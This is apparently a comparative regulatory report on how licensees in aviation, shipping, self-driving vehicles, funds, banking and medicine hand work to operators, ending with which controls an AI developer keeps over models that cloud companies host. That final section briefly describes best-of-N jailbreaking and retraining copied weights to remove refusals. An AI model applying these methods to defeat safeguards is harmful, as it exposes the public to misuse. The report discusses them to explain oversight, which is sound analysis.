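Larkfield has given up control under the 1963 test, and it broke the law if it did so without the FCC's consent. Under the 2003 standard, it has kept control and, according to the FCC, only has to send a notice within 14 days of signing and at least 21 days before Tern starts operating. The change is clearest in the last row. The appeals court was not persuaded by Thompson's right to dismiss Amcell for cause, but a licensee now needs a similar right to show that it has kept control.

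The two standards would again lead to the same conclusion if Larkfield's engineer left and nobody replaced her. Larkfield would keep all its rights under the lease but would no longer oversee anything.

Suppose Tern turns up the power and drowns out a neighbouring network. The FCC requires Larkfield to act immediately and, if Tern refuses to cooperate, to use every legal means to stop it. Unless Larkfield can switch off the transmitters itself, stopping Tern might take days. That delay is usually tolerable with radio, because the interference ends when the transmitter stops, but it could be far too long at a reactor.

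The leasing standard also does not consider whether the licensee depends on its tenant financially. If Tern's rent made up most of Larkfield's income, or if Tern had lent Larkfield the money to buy the licence, Larkfield would hesitate to end the lease, much as SNR and Northstar could hardly afford to dismiss DISH. The FCC partly addressed this problem by letting its small-business rules override the leasing rules where they conflict. But the small-business rules protect the auction discounts, and would not address an ordinary licensee's dependence on its tenant.

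## When does the safety duty stay with the licensee, and when does it move to the operator?

The FCC lets a company leasing out its spectrum choose whether to keep the main responsibility for compliance or pass it to the lessee. Transport law usually makes this choice for the companies. The safety duty stays with the certificate holder in American charter aviation, while in shipping it moves to whoever takes over running the ship. Britain's new law on self-driving vehicles divides the duty between the company responsible for the driving software and the company that oversees the journeys.

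### Aviation: the duty stays with the certificate holder

American regulations define *operational control* as authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. It includes scheduling crews and aircraft, accepting bookings, checking the weather and planning routes. A company that sells charter flights needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and is responsible for operational control of every flight under that certificate.

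On 2 February 2005 a chartered Challenger jet failed to lift off at Teterboro, New Jersey. It left the end of the runway at about 110 knots, crossed a six-lane road, struck a car and hit a building. Nobody died, but both pilots and two people in the car were seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Runway Overrun and Collision* (2006) that the jet was too heavy at the front, and that the pilots had filled the fuel tanks and taken on eight passengers without calculating the balance.

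Platinum Jet Management, the company that ran the flight, had no charter certificate. It had looked into getting one, but in November 2003 it agreed to fly under Darby Aviation's certificate for a flat monthly fee. The agreement left operational control with Darby, but Darby earned nothing extra for supervising flights, and Platinum supplied the aircraft, pilots, maintenance and scheduling.

Platinum was supposed to fax Darby a passenger list and a weight and balance form before each charter, but nobody at Darby had to approve them. Investigators found that Platinum's pilots routinely altered the aircraft's empty weight on the forms to bring the totals within limits. Anyone at Darby who compared a few forms would have noticed that the empty weight listed for the same aircraft kept changing.

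The pilots at Teterboro did not fill in the form. The passengers were paying customers, but the pilots treated the trip as a private flight because they knew the captain had not yet qualified to fly charters for Darby. The first officer had completed only 22 of his 31 required hours of ground training, and his medical certificate was no longer valid for commercial flying. Darby apparently did not know about the flight, so it could not have stopped it.

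The NTSB concluded that each company had taken on parts of operational control, depending on the flight, and that neither was rigorous about it. The FAA's local inspectors knew about the agreement and did not object. The inspector for Darby's flight operations never visited Platinum, partly because Platinum held no certificate for him to oversee. If Platinum had applied for its own certificate, the government would probably have discovered that its owner was not a US citizen, which barred the company from flying paying passengers within the country.

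The FAA suspended Darby's certificate in March 2005. A month later, an administrative law judge reversed the suspension, finding that Platinum, not Darby, was responsible for the flight. The ruling accurately described who made the decisions that morning, but it would have let a certificate holder escape its duty by neglecting it. In May the full NTSB, which also hears appeals in such cases, restored the suspension. Darby later got its certificate back under stricter terms.

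### How the FAA tightened its rules

In October 2005 the FAA said that to have adequate operational control, a certificate holder must know in time whether its pilots are on duty and fit to fly under the rest rules, be able to order a crew to delay, cancel or divert a flight, and have enough authority to make the crew obey. This is stricter than the NRC's test for reactors, which sets no time limit.

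The FAA reviewed 85 charter companies after the crash, and the results suggested that many other companies had agreements like Darby's. In December 2006 it published a revised operations specification, a document that forms part of each company's authority to fly. AVweb described the revision as a direct reaction to the Teterboro findings. The version in the FAA's *Identification of Direct Employees Exercising Operational Control* (2018) covers most of what went wrong at Teterboro.

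| What happened at Darby and Platinum | What the 2018 version requires |
|---|---|
| Darby had operational control under the agreement, but Platinum exercised most of it | The certificate holder's responsibility overrides any contract, and it cannot transfer or share that responsibility |
| Platinum supplied aircraft and pilots as a package | A certificate holder may not accept such a package from a company that has no certificate of its own |
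| Nobody at Darby checked the crew before the flight | A manager whom the certificate holder employs directly, and who is not flying the trip, must know that the crew are qualified and the aircraft is airworthy |
| The pilots treated a charter as a private flight | The certificate holder must tell the captain which flights are charters and that it is responsible for them |

The ban on packages of aircraft and crew was not new. The FAA had tacitly allowed companies to ignore it.

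These checks would have grounded the Teterboro crew if Darby had known about the flight, but they might not have caught the loading error. The manager has to check the crew and the aircraft, but the pilots can decide on the company's behalf whether a particular flight can start safely, and a fully qualified crew could make the same mistake.

The rule also covers pilots who work for two companies. Many charter jets belong to businesses that use them privately at other times. A charter company may employ a pilot who also works for the jet's owner, but it must be free to choose someone else. If the owner can insist on its own pilots, the FAA treats the arrangement as a package. Pilots must also know that they may face legal action if, during a charter, they follow the owner's instructions instead of the certificate holder's. A charter captain should find out before take-off which company he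 or she is acting for, while the shared executive at Vogtle had to work that out for himself.

Owners can still use their aircraft for private flights under their own control and responsibility. Control of a jet can therefore pass between two companies several times a week, but only one of them has it on any given flight. When the jet returns to charter work, the charter company must either have kept up its own maintenance programme throughout or check the aircraft first.

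Holland & Knight's *FAA Implementing New Policy on Operational Control for Charter Operators* (2007) reported that the change caused significant problems for some charter companies and aircraft owners in the first weeks. By mid-March 2007, about a fifth of certificate holders still lacked the new specification, according to Shackelford's *FAA issues revised guidance on operational control*. The FAA gave them until the end of June to get it, after which those without it would have no approved system of operational control.

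The main advantage of this approach is that passengers and inspectors have one company to hold responsible, and that company cannot use a contract as an excuse. Its managers can stop an unsafe flight, and so can the captain. The weakness is that a company can keep the duty after it has stopped carrying it out, as Darby did, and this can go unnoticed until an inspector checks or an aircraft crashes. The NRC could handle a similar case by adding the operating company to the reactor's licence, but a company in Platinum's position has to qualify for its own certificate or leave the flying to a company that has one.

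### Shipping: the duty moves to the manager

A shipowner often hires a management company to crew, maintain and run its ships. It may instead lease a ship without a crew to a *bareboat charterer*, which then operates it. Under the International Safety Management Code, either the manager or the charterer can take over the safety duty.

The IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Code in 1993 after accident investigations had revealed serious errors by management. The Code became mandatory in 1998 under the main treaty on safety at sea. It places nearly all its duties on "the Company", which is the shipowner unless another organisation has assumed responsibility for operating the ship and agreed to take over all the Code's duties. A European Union regulation (2006) uses much the same definition.

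The word "all" prevents some of the confusion that arose between Darby and Platinum. A manager cannot become the responsible company for maintenance while the owner remains responsible for emergencies. The company can delegate tasks, for example to an agency that recruits the crew, but it must periodically check that everyone doing them is meeting the company's obligations. The owner must give the new company's name to the government of the country where the ship is registered (the flag state).

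The company then needs a *document of compliance*, which shows that it can meet the Code's requirements. The flag state, or an organisation acting for it, issues the document for up to five years and checks the company every year. The document covers only the types of ship named in it, so a manager whose document names only bulk carriers cannot use it to run an oil tanker. Each ship also carries a safety management certificate, which confirms that the company and the crew work to the approved safety system.

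The company must also appoint a *designated person ashore*, who monitors the safety of each ship and has direct access to the company's top management. If a captain has asked three times for a replacement pump and the maintenance department has done nothing, the designated person can take the matter to the chief executive. The Code does not expressly give this person the power to stop a ship, but it requires the company to give the captain overriding authority to make decisions about safety and pollution.

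The shipping rule improves on the aviation rule because the regulator examines the company that runs the ship. Platinum avoided any such examination by using Darby's certificate. A ship manager can't use the owner's papers in the same way, because it must hold its own document of compliance.

But the Code requires very little of an owner that has handed over operation, and the owner may still control the money. Suppose an owner pays a manager a fixed annual budget, and the manager wants to take a ship out of service to repair its steering gear. If the owner refuses to pay, the manager can keep the ship in port, but the owner can then replace the manager with a less cautious one that holds the required document. The designated person may be little help, because he has a right to see only the manager's chief executive, not the owner's.

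The manager may also be the owner's affiliate. The Code requires the company to provide adequate resources and support from shore, but does not separately test the company's finances. An owner could therefore move the duty to a sister company that has competent staff and almost no money of its own. The sister company would be responsible for safety while the parent decided how much that company could spend, much as Maine Yankee's owners could affect the plant through its budget.

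The captain and the manager can both stop an unsafe voyage. The flag state can act against the manager's whole fleet, because if the manager loses its document of compliance, its ships should lose their certificates too. This gives a manager with forty ships a strong reason to fix serious problems on any of them. It may also make a flag state reluctant to withdraw the document, since that would also stop ships that have nothing wrong with them.

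### Self-driving vehicles: two companies share the duty

The software in a self-driving car does much of what a captain does on a ship or an aircraft, and the company that runs the car may not have helped write it. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* therefore divides the duty between two companies. The Act applies to vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally without anyone watching the road and ready to intervene. The government's explanatory notes to the Act describe how the roles fit together.

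| Role | Responsible for | Who this might be |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | How the vehicle drives, and whether it continues to meet the legal standard for self-driving | The manufacturer or software developer |
| Licensed operator, for journeys that need no responsible person in the vehicle | Detecting and responding to problems during a journey, maintenance and insurance | A fleet company, or the developer itself |
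| Holder of a passenger permit | Meeting the permit's conditions for carrying passengers | A ride-hailing company |
| User-in-charge, in vehicles that need a person on board | Insurance, roadworthiness and being ready to take over when the car asks, but not how it drives itself | The person in the driver's seat |

The notes compare the licensed operator to a bus company in some respects. The operator must know where its vehicles are and look after them, but it is not responsible for how they drive. Both the self-driving entity and the operator must be of good repute, financially sound and competent to carry out their own duties.

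Dividing the duty this way makes each company responsible for what it can control. A fleet manager cannot rewrite the software, and the developer may not know that a car has a flat tyre. The Act also requires a public register naming the self-driving entity for each authorised vehicle, so an injured pedestrian would not have to search private contracts to find out who was responsible for the driving. None of the charter paperwork at Teterboro named Darby, so the passengers there had no such help.

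The division of duties is weakest when a problem involves both companies. If a car stops at a junction because its software has misread a traffic light, the operator's staff take ten minutes to notice, and a crash results, each company can blame the other. The companies also need each other's information. An operator may see the same near miss every week at one roundabout, but only the developer can correct it. The Act lets the government require both companies to share information, including with private businesses, but leaves the details to later regulations.

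The government can suspend an authorisation, or temporarily change its terms, if it suspects that a vehicle has committed a traffic offence or no longer meets the standard, and plans to investigate. One authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so a suspension could stop all the cars that use a particular system, whichever company runs them. A flag state that withdraws a document of compliance, by contrast, stops the ships of one manager. The suspension can take effect as soon as the government notifies the self-driving entity, which might be before an operator hears about it. The Act requires further rules to reduce the risk that people unknowingly keep using a suspended vehicle.

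California used a similar power in November 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which three of its cars drove into a construction zone. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other American markets, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*. It had recalled 3,900 cars in June over a software problem that could lead them into closed construction zones, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. A local fleet company could have cleared the three cars off the road, but it could not have corrected the software or kept Waymo's cars off freeways in other cities.

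### How much of the British law is in use?

Most of the British scheme is not yet in operation. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* noted in 2026 that many provisions of the Automated Vehicles Act were not in force. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence that closed in March 2026, still sought views on how to authorise vehicles and license operators. An encyclopedia entry on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the government's target for the full scheme as late 2027, pushed back from 2026.

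The part on passenger permits came into force on 15 May 2026 and allows trials without a safety driver. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that no company had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. Waymo had hoped to launch a full service there by that month, but this has slipped to 2027.

### Uber and Wayve in London

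London's first robotaxi service opened on 3 September 2026 under the older minicab rules. Wayve, a British developer, supplies the cars and the software that drives them, and passengers book through Uber. The service had 15 cars, according to UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London*. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, requires the booking company, the driver and the vehicle to be licensed by the same authority, a rule that Business Motoring's *TfL grants Wayve and Uber Private Hire Vehicle licences* called a "triple lock".

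A licensed driver sits at the wheel of every car and is legally responsible for it throughout the journey, even while Wayve's software is driving. The driver can brake, so it is clear who can stop an unsafe journey. But the driver is answerable for driving done by software they had no part in designing. They may also come to trust the software too much, a risk the Act's explanatory notes raise about ordinary motorists using driver assistance. And if an update made all 15 cars drive badly, each driver could stop only their own car.

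A car in Whitehall once stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of the road, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue. The safety driver steered round it. Bloomberg's *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London* reports that Wayve eventually plans to offer driverless rides in cars built by Nissan. If the same thing happened on one of those rides, with Wayve as the self-driving entity and Uber as the licensed operator, Wayve would be responsible for the misjudgement, and Uber for noticing that the car was stuck and dealing with it.

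Wayve and Uber might have a more serious disagreement after a near miss. One might want to keep the cars running while it studied the data, and the other might want them off the road. The sections of the Act that create the two roles do not give either company the power to overrule the other. Until the government writes the detailed rules, the companies would have to settle this in their contract.

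## How much can a fund, bank or medical practice hand over before its licence is an empty shell?

An investment manager in the European Union can hand over so much of its work that the law no longer treats it as the manager. EU law calls such a firm a *letter-box entity*, because it has a licence and an address but does little of the work. Darby Aviation was in roughly that position when it let Platinum Jet fly under its charter certificate. Banks and, in some American states, medical practices face similar limits on what they can hand over.

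### The letter-box test

The test applies to managers of *alternative investment funds*, which include hedge funds, private equity funds and many property funds. These managers often delegate the choice of investments to a specialist firm, which may be in another country or under the same parent. Under Article 82 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 231/2013* (2013), a manager becomes a letter-box entity in any one of four situations:

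1. It no longer has the expertise and resources to supervise the delegated work effectively and manage the risks of delegating it.
2. It can no longer take the key decisions that belong to its senior management, particularly on how to carry out the fund's investment policy and strategy.
3. It loses its contractual rights to inquire, inspect, have access or give instructions, or can no longer use them in practice.
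4. It delegates investment management to an extent that exceeds "by a substantial margin" what it does itself.

The first condition resembles the British rule that a nuclear licensee must be an intelligent customer, and the second is close to the American test of final decision-making authority. The third goes further than the American test because a right that the manager cannot use does not count. The fourth limits how much work a licensee can delegate, even if it supervises the delegate well.

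The regulation sets no percentage limit on how much a fund manager can delegate. Supervisors must assess the whole arrangement, including how much the delegated assets matter to the fund's risks and returns, which tasks the manager has kept, and whether the delegate belongs to the same corporate group. Investment management includes controlling a fund's risks as well as choosing its investments, so a manager can delegate all the buying and selling and still argue that it does much of the work.

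Suppose Corrib Funds, an imaginary manager in Dublin, lets an affiliate in New York choose every investment for a €1 billion fund, while Corrib's four staff set limits on borrowing and on the size of any single holding. A supervisor who looked only at the assets would find that Corrib had delegated all of them, and would miss the task it kept, which is deciding how much risk the fund can take. When the affiliate exceeds a limit, Corrib's staff are doing part of the manager's job if they see it the same day and can order a sale. If they find out from a monthly report that the affiliate writes, Corrib probably fails the first condition and perhaps the fourth.

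Corrib's contract must give it the right to instruct, inspect and dismiss the affiliate. Corrib must be able to justify the whole structure to its supervisor, for example by citing lower costs or the affiliate's expertise. It must also be able to keep the work going if the arrangement ends. The affiliate cannot pass the work to a third firm without Corrib's written consent, and general consent given in advance is not enough.

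When the two firms belong to the same group, the regulation also requires an assessment of how far the delegate controls or can influence the manager. If the New York firm owned Corrib, it could replace the directors who ordered it to sell.

### What changed in 2026

*Directive (EU) 2024/927* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024), known as AIFMD II, tightened the rules around the letter-box test. Member states had to put it into national law by 16 April 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Delegation under AIFMD II* (2025), the directive keeps the existing approach to delegation but extends it to more services, such as investment advice. In its *AIFMD 2.0 Overview note* (2025), Simmons & Simmons expected a matching amendment to the regulation that contains the test.

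A fund manager now needs at least two EU residents working full time on senior management, according to Skadden's *AIFMD II Roundup* (2026). This is easy to check, but two people could not properly oversee delegates for fifty funds. Supervisors may learn more from the reports required from 16 April 2027, in which managers must state how many full-time-equivalent staff they have for day-to-day portfolio and risk management, and whether they have close links to each delegate. A supervisor could then identify a manager with three such staff and €20 billion under management, but could not tell from the number whether the three had ever overruled anyone.

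The industry's main argument for delegation is expertise. A&L Goodbody's *AIFMD 2 changes relating to delegation, authorisation, reporting and conflicts of interest* notes that the directive's recitals recognise that delegation helps managers run portfolios efficiently and gain knowledge of particular markets. This is a good argument, because a Luxembourg firm that wants to buy offices in Tokyo will probably do better by hiring people there than by judging the market from home. The fourth condition could hurt investors if it led a firm to keep work that it does badly.

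### Should a sister company count as a delegate?

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the rules for corporate groups. Under its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a manager that relied on authorised EU firms in its own group would no longer count as delegating. It would have to tell its supervisor which firms did the work and would remain liable for what they did.

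The Commission objects to the cost of the current rules, under which each manager in a group must maintain its own staff and systems, and must investigate and monitor a sister company much as it would an outside one. EFAMA, the European fund industry's association, supported most of the wider package in *European Commission's ambitious market integration package addresses many barriers* (2025).

The existing regulation calls for closer scrutiny when a manager delegates to a member of its own group, whereas the proposal would grant an exemption. If Corrib's affiliate were in Paris, Corrib could pass it every investment decision without any of that work counting as delegation. William Fry's *EC Markets Integration and Supervision* says that managers would still have to avoid becoming letter-box entities. But a supervisor would find it hard to apply the fourth condition, which compares delegated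 work with retained work, if work inside the group no longer counted as delegated. In 2000, American nuclear regulators rejected a narrower exemption for affiliates.

Several member states had other doubts. The Council of the EU's *Progress Report on the Market Integration and Supervision Package (MISP)* (2026) records their concerns about how the exemption would fit with other rules for firms in a group, and about which national supervisor would be responsible for what. By September the governments' draft amendments would still have simplified delegation within groups, according to Roux's *EU govts look to soften asset-manager provisions in capital markets reform law* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) announced an agreed position on the package on 9 October, but The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into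 investment* noted that talks with the European Parliament could start only once Parliament had its own position. Sister companies still count as delegates for now, and *EU Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026) gave December 2026 as the tentative date for the committee vote.

### Banks and their sister companies

Bank regulators in the UK and the EU do not assume that outsourcing within a group is safer. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidance for EU bank supervisors, issued guidelines on outsourcing in 2019. According to Mondaq's *Third Party Risk Management* (2025), they cover any arrangement in which a bank has another party do something it would otherwise do itself. The guidelines require a bank to keep enough substance to avoid becoming an "empty shell", and its board remains responsible for everything the bank outsources. A contract with a sister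 company must meet the same standards as one with an outsider, and the price and other terms should be those that two unrelated firms would agree.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) takes the same view in its supervisory statement on outsourcing, which has applied since March 2022. Both regulators let a bank take account of any extra control it has over a company in its group. This makes sense for a parent bank that buys services from its subsidiary, but a subsidiary that buys from its parent usually has less control than an ordinary customer, because it cannot easily threaten to switch suppliers.

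TSB, a British bank owned by the Spanish bank Sabadell, hired Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, to build and run a new banking platform. When TSB moved its customers' data to the platform in April 2018, the platform immediately began to fail. The failures affected every branch and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December.

The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022 for failing to manage the move and its outsourcing risks. In April 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the arrangement properly. SABIS relied on dozens of subcontractors, so TSB also needed evidence that they were ready.

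TSB was hardly an empty shell. It had thousands of employees, a board and a contract, and it could have postponed the move. Large computer projects also fail inside single companies, so the group relationship may not have been decisive. But the case shows that a licensee can meet the formal limits on outsourcing and still fail to question an affiliate when it most needs to. The rules did stop TSB from passing the blame to SABIS, although the fine came more than four years after the failure.

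In July 2025 the EBA (2025) published a draft to replace its 2019 guidelines, covering services other than information technology. A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on draft guidelines for third-party risk management* (2025) reported that boards would stay fully accountable, and Thomas Murray's *EBA expands third party risk management* lists arrangements within a group among those covered. BPFI, the Irish banks' association, objected to the broad scope in its *Response to EBA CP on the sound management of third party risk* (2025). It asked the EBA to concentrate on arrangements that materially affect a bank's operations, which is reasonable if banks would otherwise have to write exit plans for minor services such as catering. DLA Piper (2026) expected the final text by April 2026, or possibly later, after which banks would have about two years to update their contracts.

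### When a technology company runs a critical function

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed how banks, insurers, fund managers and most other financial firms use technology suppliers. Under Article 28, a bank that runs its payments on a cloud company's computers remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations.

The strictest terms apply when the supplier supports a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or compliance with the law.

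- **Audit:** The contract must give the bank, anyone it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance.
- **Exit:** The bank needs a tested plan for leaving without disrupting its business. The supplier must keep providing the service during a transition period long enough for the bank to move to another supplier or bring the work in-house.
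- **Termination:** The bank must be able to end the contract in certain cases, for example if the supplier has shown weaknesses in managing its technology risks or if the bank's supervisor can no longer supervise the bank effectively.

A small bank will struggle to use these rights against a very large supplier. It may have no one on staff who could audit a cloud company's data centre, and moving its main systems could take years. The exit plan is still useful, because a bank that has to write and test one will find out which systems it cannot move.

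DORA partly makes up for this weakness by having European authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The authorities can inspect these companies and make recommendations. If a company ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or stop using its service, which would be drastic if hundreds of banks used it. Technology companies that serve only their own group are exempt from designation, so a company like SABIS would not be overseen this way. Its contract with the bank would still have to meet DORA's requirements.

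### Doctors who own practices on paper

Many American states forbid ordinary companies to practise medicine or employ doctors. Oregon's rule dates from a 1947 state Supreme Court decision. Investors get round it by using the "friendly physician" model, as Hooper Lundy's *Oregon imposes major restrictions on PC-MSO models* calls it. A doctor owns the practice, and a *management services organisation* supplies nearly everything else under a contract. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Oregon and California put corporate medicine to the test* (2026) describes the concern that the contract's terms on staffing, billing, pay and governance may let the management company decide how the practice operates.

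Oregon and California both passed laws in 2025 limiting how much control a medical practice can hand over. California's law, Senate Bill 351, is the narrower of the two. *An Update on the Implementation and Implications of Oregon's New CPOM Laws* (Elliott, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) explains Oregon's Senate Bill 951 and a second bill that amended it.

| | Oregon, SB 951 | California, SB 351 |
|---|---|---|
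| Whom it restricts | Management companies and their owners, directors, staff and contractors | Private equity groups and hedge funds involved with medical or dental practices |
| Decisions about care | Clinical standards, staffing levels and time with patients | Tests, referrals, treatment options, working hours and number of patients |
| Decisions about staff | Hiring, dismissal, schedules and pay of clinicians | Hiring and dismissal on grounds of clinical competence |
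| Decisions about business | Prices, coding, billing policy, advertising under another firm's name, and contracts with insurers and others | Coding, billing, equipment, supplies and the terms for contracts with insurers |
| Ownership devices | Holding or financing a majority of the practice's shares, voting them by proxy, issuing them, paying dividends on them, or controlling their sale | Adds no limits of this kind |
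| Clauses it makes void | Most non-competition, secrecy and non-disparagement clauses | Clauses that stop clinicians competing after they leave or criticising the quality of care |
| Who can enforce it | The attorney general and private parties | The attorney general |
| In force | January 2026 for new arrangements, January 2029 for those that existed before 9 June 2025 | January 2026 |

Oregon's law forbids a management company from exercising "de facto control" over a practice in a way that affects clinical decisions or the quality of care. American telecommunications law uses the same phrase, but Oregon's list of examples concerns "ultimate decision-making authority", which is closer to the nuclear test. A company that recommends every staffing level to a doctor who always agrees could therefore claim that the doctor decides. A court could reject that claim because the list is not exhaustive.

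Oregon's limits on management companies' control over who owns a practice should make the doctor's consent more meaningful. These companies have often been able to force an owner to sell the practice's shares to a more cooperative doctor. In Oregon they can now do so only for specific reasons, such as the owner's death, the loss of a medical licence, or a breach of the management contract. Only the practice's licensed shareholders or directors can remove a doctor who serves as a director or officer, with exceptions for misconduct and similar grounds. A doctor who refuses to cut the number of night staff is therefore much harder to replace. But the exception for breach of contract weakens this protection, because a company could look for some other breach after a disagreement about care.

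Oregon also restricts people from holding posts in both companies, an arrangement the NRC accepted at Vogtle. A doctor who is a director or officer of both the practice and the management company is exempt only if, among other conditions, the doctor owns less than 25% of the practice and takes no pay from the management company for the role, and the companies date from before 2024. Elliott and colleagues expect that many existing arrangements will need restructuring as a result.

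Management companies can still handle accounts, budgets, premises and compliance, and can advise on contracts with insurers. They argue that doctors are often poor at this work and have better uses for their time. The Oregon Medical Association, which testified for the law, also recognised the corporate interest in investing and making care more efficient, according to the American Medical Association's *Behind Oregon's first-in-nation law curbing corporate medicine*. The law probably burdens practices most in their dealings with insurers, because a small practice must now make the final decisions in negotiations with large insurers, which many used to leave to their management company.

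### The first test in court

Eugene Emergency Physicians, a local group of doctors, had staffed emergency departments for the hospital system PeaceHealth for more than 30 years. In February 2026 PeaceHealth announced that it would replace the group at three Oregon hospitals through ApolloMD, a Georgia management company. The new doctors would work for Lane Emergency Physicians, a company wholly owned by one doctor in Illinois with links to ApolloMD.

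The local group sued and asked for an injunction in April. It called the new company a front, and alleged that ApolloMD negotiated the company's contracts, recruited under its own name, and dictated staffing and pay. Each of these is on Oregon's list. The judge heard witnesses from all the companies and expressed scepticism that the arrangement was legal. PeaceHealth, ApolloMD and the new company had no written contracts with one another, so the judge could not have decided the matter from contract terms.

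PeaceHealth then dropped ApolloMD and agreed three-year terms with the local doctors, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Oregon Lawsuit Validates State Law Targeting Corporate Control of Medicine* (2026). The project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, called this the law's first major victory. The law probably affected the outcome, but PeaceHealth also faced a petition with more than 6,800 signatures and a request from the governor to reconsider. PeaceHealth apparently reversed its decision before the judge ruled, so management companies still do not know how much influence counts as de facto control.

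The right to sue may do as much to prevent empty shells as the list of reserved decisions. A fund supervisor depends largely on what managers report about themselves, and few outsiders would know that Corrib's four employees never question New York. In Eugene, the plaintiffs knew how an emergency department works and had a strong reason to investigate who would be running theirs. They also stood to lose their contract, so a court has to treat their account with some caution. When a management company takes over a practice with the owner's consent, there is no displaced rival to complain. Oregon would then depend on the doctors who work there to speak up, which the ban on most secrecy and non-disparagement clauses should make easier.

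## What must a developer hold to control a model that another firm runs?

An AI developer whose model runs on another company's computers may be unable to find out what people use it for, whereas a doctor who owns an Oregon practice can walk into the emergency department and see who is treating the patients. How much the developer still controls depends on which of these seven powers it has.

1. Training the model's behaviour requires the *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, and a lot of computing power. A developer that cannot retrain a model has to work around whatever faults it had on delivery.
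2. Keeping the weights means that nobody else has a usable copy. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer, or train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests.
3. Approving release requires a contract or a technical lock that stops the host from offering a version too early. Otherwise customers may be using a model before the developer has finished testing it.
4. Setting instructions and filters requires access to the software around the model. Many filters are *classifiers*, programs that score requests and answers for danger and can block them. Without this access, the developer has to retrain the model to stop a newly discovered trick.
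5. Seeing logs requires somebody to store users' requests (*prompts*) and the model's answers, and to let the developer search them. A developer without logs will miss misuse that is spread over many requests.
6. Changing or withdrawing a version requires control of the computers, or a host that acts when asked. Without either, a faulty version stays in use.
7. Cutting off a user requires knowing which account is responsible and being able to block it. A developer that can't do this has to rely on the host, or withdraw the model from everybody.

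### Before delivery and during use

A developer uses the first three powers mostly before it delivers a model, and the other four while people are using it. A great advantage of control before delivery is that trained refusals stay in the model wherever it runs, even on a network the developer cannot reach. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes these built-in refusals from a developer's usage policy and from the cloud's own abuse detection. It warns government customers that the refusals vary between model families and between versions of one model.

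Refusals work poorly against an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes one such attack in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get through. If the model refuses 299 out of 300 versions, the attacker still gets an answer, but anyone reading the logs could have spotted the attempt long before the last version. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be just as hard to recognise from a single request.

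A host may also let customers modify the developer's model. Microsoft lets customers train their own versions of OpenAI's models. It uses automated tests to determine whether each new version can be deployed, and OpenAI has no access to the customer's training data. So Microsoft, not OpenAI, does the safety check on the modified model.

### The same model on different terms

Amazon sells access to Claude in two ways. On Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, AWS runs Claude. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see logs or prompts. Under the other arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the service and AWS handles logins and billing. Anthropic has far more control under this second arrangement, even though a customer could buy the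 same model from the same cloud company either way.

Microsoft and Google also offer models on more than one set of terms.

| Service | Who runs it | Who can see prompts | Who monitors abuse | Who can suspend a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for the strongest models | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic |
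| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on Microsoft's computers or its own | Anthropic, for flagged content | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic |
| OpenAI models sold by Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, for flagged content | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Google, and perhaps Anthropic | Google and Anthropic, for the strongest models | Google |

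The strictest monitoring on Bedrock applies to Claude Fable, the strongest Claude model that Anthropic offers to the general public. AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS keeps Fable prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have its staff review them, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. If a customer's settings forbid retention, Bedrock returns an error. AWS keeps nothing from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because AWS does not share the Fable content with Anthropic, Anthropic can require AWS to watch for misuse but cannot read the logs to check how well AWS does it.

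Anthropic runs Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock, even if the customer chooses to have it on Microsoft's computers. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* states that in that case, content flagged by its safety systems stays on those computers for Anthropic to review, while the classifiers' scores go to Anthropic's own systems. Microsoft has evaluated the models it sells directly, which include OpenAI's, but not Anthropic's. This division is sensible, since Microsoft has tested the models it runs itself.

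Google and Anthropic give different accounts of what happens to Fable 5 prompts. Google Cloud tells customers they must agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic tells them the retained data stays in Google Cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools search the data there, or one company's documentation may be out of date. Google also has a version of Claude that Anthropic manages, listed in Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*.

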